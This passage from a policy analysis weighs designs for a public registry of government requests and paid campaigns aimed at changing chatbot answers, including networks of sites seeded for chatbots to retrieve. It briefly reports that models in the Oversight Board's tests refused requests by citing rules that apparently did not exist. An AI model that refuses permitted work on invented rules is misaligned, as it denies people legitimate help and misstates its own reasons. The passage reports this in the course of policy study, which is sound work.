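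The Oversight Board's proposal comes closest to a log of government contacts. It wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output. The disclosures would cover every stage from training to regular reviews after release. Google, Meta and X already publish information about government requests to remove content. The Board does not specify a form, a deadline or a penalty.

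A single total of government requests would not be enough. A government that dislikes a post can cite national law, or it can report the post for breaking Meta's own rules, which makes the removal look like routine moderation. The Board therefore asked Meta, in earlier recommendations, to count the two kinds of request separately. An AI developer would need to make the same distinction in its log, because an embassy could describe its complaint as a report of an inaccurate answer.

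The Oversight Board also wants chatbots to tell users when legal restrictions or government pressure have affected an answer, and to name the country. Developers would have to write these notices from their own records, because models in the Board's tests sometimes refused requests by citing rules that, as far as the researchers could tell, did not exist.

The FTC's draft and the Board's report came out in the same month. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, called the FTC's premise speculative and contrasted it with the Board's findings, which he thought revealed a real problem. A log would help explain why models were more reluctant to criticise repressive governments, the main question the Board could not answer. If a company had received no requests from those governments, training data or its own caution would be a more likely explanation.

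The Global Network Initiative's *AI Governance Annex* goes further by asking both the government and the company to document a government's intervention in an AI service. The annex is nonbinding guidance, and it does not call for these records to be published.

### The registry in Senator Blackburn's draft bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, contains sections called "Foreign agent registration requirement" and "Public registry". The bill would require foreign developers to appoint a US resident as an agent to accept legal papers on their behalf, and the Attorney General would publish a list of these agents. A foreign developer without an agent could not offer its product in the United States. Despite their names, neither section deals with foreign influence.

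The list would therefore include a Chinese developer that offers a chatbot to Americans, whether or not anyone had tried to influence that chatbot. It would omit a ministry that paid an Ohio firm to influence ChatGPT. The list could still help to enforce a different registry, since officials would know where to serve legal papers on a foreign developer that failed to file.

The draft also requires yearly audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias. An audit might show that a model favours one side of a dispute, but it would not show who caused the slant.

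### Three ways to build a registry

A registry could collect reports from people who try to influence models, from developers, or from both. The details in the table are illustrative and do not come from any bill.

| | Agent filing | Developer filing | Matched filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone whom a foreign state pays and directs to influence models | Developers with more than a million users in the country | Both |
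| What counts as an attempt | Publishing political content aimed at models, organising ratings, or asking a developer to change how a model treats a political subject | A foreign government's request to change answers, training data, search sources or instructions; a covert network of sites that the developer has blocked | Anything in the other two columns |
| Threshold | $3,500 from one state in a year | None for government requests; for websites, only networks the developer has acted against | The same for each side |
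| Public fields | Client, intermediaries, fees, web addresses, dates, developers contacted and what the agent asked for | Government office, date, request, legal basis and outcome; for networks, web addresses and action taken | All of these, and whether the two sides' entries agree |
| Delay before publication | 7 days for web addresses, 30 days for contacts with developers | 90 days | 7 days for agents' web addresses, 90 days for everything else |
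| Penalty | A fine of up to the whole fee, and prosecution for wilful concealment | A fine for knowingly leaving out an entry | The same fines, but a mismatch alone leads only to questions |

The $3,500 threshold is the LDA's quarterly figure, applied here to a whole year. The threshold for developers adapts an example in Blackburn's draft, which suggests applying other duties to firms that process more than a million people's data a year. The developer threshold would exempt a university group that releases a small research model.

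Seven days is longer than FARA's 48-hour deadline, but developers would usually still get the addresses before they use the next monthly crawl. The longer delay for developers gives them time to check who is behind a network and lets investigators follow leads before the operators see the disclosure.

The registry would match contacts differently from web pages. An agent who approached a developer would have to provide a registration number, which both would include in their reports. If the agent reported a meeting and the developer did not, the registry's staff would ask why. This would help most when the agent is a private consultant, whose client the developer might not know.

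For web pages, the registry would send developers the addresses that agents had filed, and each developer would report how often its chatbot had retrieved pages from them. Abdalla notes the tension between keeping data to improve an AI service and collecting less to protect privacy. A running count for each website would avoid much of this problem, because the developer could produce it without keeping users' questions.

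### How the designs handle three test cases

| Test case | Agent filing | Developer filing | Matched filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled contractor | Caught, with the client, fees and pages | Probably missed | Caught, with figures for how often chatbots used the pages |
| Overseas network | Missed | Caught if the developer finds and blocks it | Caught if the developer finds and blocks it |
| Private embassy request | Missed, because diplomats are exempt | Caught if staff record it | Caught if staff record it |

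Requiring agents to file works well for the labelled contractor, but FARA already makes such a firm register, so the filing would mainly add a usable list of web addresses and a direct statement that the firm was trying to influence models. The requirement could also lead to over-reporting. The table specifies political content so that a firm promoting a country's beaches doesn't have to file, but a travel guide to a disputed province could be both tourism and politics.

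A developer would probably not report the contractor's sites, because it would have little reason to investigate or block openly labelled pages. If it did block them, the registry might list an honest firm alongside covert networks, so each entry should state whether the site named its sponsor.

The registry would have to rely on the developer to report the overseas network. The developer can see which sites its chatbot keeps retrieving but often can't tell who owns them, so it should be able to leave the sponsor's name blank instead of guessing. It could then list the fake local news sites that VisionHeight found, even though nobody knew who had paid for them. If no agent had filed those addresses, investigators would have a reason to look more closely, though an American sponsor would have had no duty to file.

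Developers will also make mistakes about innocent publishers. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 account bans and received 398,000 appeals. Those bans concerned users rather than websites, but they show how often a company can reverse a decision when someone objects. A small news site listed in a government registry by mistake could lose readers and advertisers. The developer should have to notify the site's owner where it can, and the registry should publish corrections as prominently as the original entry.

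The embassy request is the best argument for making developers file, because a registry that relied only on agents would miss it. The duty would have to cover phone calls and meetings as well as letters, and requests to any of the company's offices. Otherwise, a ministry could raise the matter with the developer's local manager in its own capital. Some requests would still go unrecorded, particularly if an official hinted at a complaint over dinner. Protecting employees who report missing entries would make it riskier for a company to leave requests out.

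A filing requirement for developers would also cover some harmless messages, such as an embassy's note that a chatbot had given the wrong address for its visa office. Registering these messages would do little harm, so the requirement needs no exemption for corrections.

If legislators could adopt only one new duty, a duty to log foreign government requests would add the most, because the public has almost no other way to learn about those requests. Keeping the log should also be manageable, since OpenAI handled almost 800 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, many of which required a legal review and a search for records. Matching entries would be more expensive and could wait until officials knew how many each side was likely to file.

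### Telling influence from ordinary search optimisation

Many companies now want chatbots to mention them, and they use much the same methods as Clock Tower X and Piro. A registry that listed every page written this way would fill up with pages from hotels, software firms and plumbers. No technical test could reliably separate a ministry's page from a hotel's, because the difference is who paid for it and why.

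Agent filing avoids this problem because firms would report the sponsor and the subject. A firm would file one entry for each campaign and attach a list of its pages, even if the campaign had a thousand articles. Developer filing needs a stricter limit because companies' automated systems take so many actions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, and a registry that published comparable numbers of blocked pages would be useless to most readers. Developers should report only coordinated networks that an employee has reviewed.

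Under this limit, a developer that investigates nothing would have nothing to report, while a careful competitor would appear to have a serious problem with foreign propaganda. In each report, the company should therefore state how many suspected networks it examined and, at least in general terms, how it looked for them.

### Trade secrets

Developers may object that a log would reveal where they get training data, how their search systems rank pages or how they detect manipulation. Some of these objections are reasonable, because a complete list of search sources would be valuable to competitors and a detailed account of a filter would help people get around it.

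However, a foreign government's request is not the developer's trade secret. The public entry could record that a ministry had asked the company to prefer its official website, and that the company had agreed, partly agreed or refused. The company could explain the technical change to the regulator in confidence. For a licensing deal with a state broadcaster, the public needs to know the parties and what the developer may use the archive for, but not the price.

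The company should not be able to withhold an entry just by calling it confidential. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets when it refused the Oversight Board's information request, and outsiders cannot judge whether that was justified. A regulator with access to the full entry could decide whether a company's claim was valid.

### Giving manipulators a guide

People could also use a registry to learn how to influence models. If it showed that one site's pages appeared in a million answers and another's in none, other governments would copy the successful site. The risk is greatest with matched filing, because that design produces the most precise figures.

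Experienced operators can already learn much of this by asking chatbots questions and checking which pages they cite. Market Brew did something similar with its simulated AI platform. The registry would mostly help less skilled operators and those who can't afford much testing. Publishing broad ranges for whole sites, not exact figures for each page, would show readers whether a campaign had reached many people without revealing which headline worked best. Approved researchers could study the exact figures.

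Publishing the addresses of a covert network would alert its operators that the developer had found them, and they could move their text to new sites. They would probably notice anyway once the chatbot stopped citing their pages. Other developers need the list sooner than the public does, so companies should share it with one another immediately. Even immediate sharing might be too slow for a breaking story like the Talarico video, which chatbots repeated the morning after it appeared.

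The registry itself could feed propaganda to models. If it stored the full text of every filed page on a government website, crawlers might copy that text, and a developer's filters might rate it as more trustworthy than the original. Officials should ask crawler operators not to copy the stored pages and should put the sponsor's name in every section of the text. The list of web addresses should remain open to software because developers need it.

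### Domestic governments and companies

A registry limited to foreign governments would leave out the US government, which has the most power over US developers. A US agency can investigate a company or cancel its contracts, while a foreign embassy usually has to rely on persuasion.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that officials could use the vague accuracy standard in the FTC's draft to pressure developers whose politics they dislike. They point out that the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, while the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after President Trump had called the company "woke". The dispute with Anthropic also involved the terms on which the military could use its models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still shows why the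 public should be able to see what officials ask developers to change.

Domestic agencies should therefore file too. Matched filing would work better for them than for embassies, because a legislature can order its own agencies to record their requests but has little power over foreign diplomats. A developer's log would also make it possible to check replies like those agencies gave the Oversight Board, which Asare-Kyei describes. Agencies should also report contract terms that affect the answers the general public receives. Terms that apply only to a chatbot for government staff raise fewer concerns.

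The registry would have to delay publishing some entries. If police asked a developer to stop its chatbot from revealing a witness's name, publishing the request immediately could defeat its purpose. A judge could approve a delay for a fixed period, during which the registry could show that it was withholding an entry. A permanent exemption for security agencies would be a mistake, because they have strong reasons both to make requests and to keep them secret.

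Ordinary companies and private citizens, such as a restaurant that asks a developer to correct its opening hours or a patient group that objects to bad medical advice, have no government power behind them. Making them file would produce a huge number of entries and discourage people from reporting errors. An exiled journalist who complains about her government's lies would have to choose between correcting a chatbot and keeping her name out of a public database.

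Companies can mislead users by paying for better treatment in a chatbot's answers. A notice next to the answer, like the disclosure on a paid review, would address this more directly than a registry entry. A state-owned company should have to file if its government directs the request, since otherwise a ministry could avoid filing by having the national airline make its complaints.
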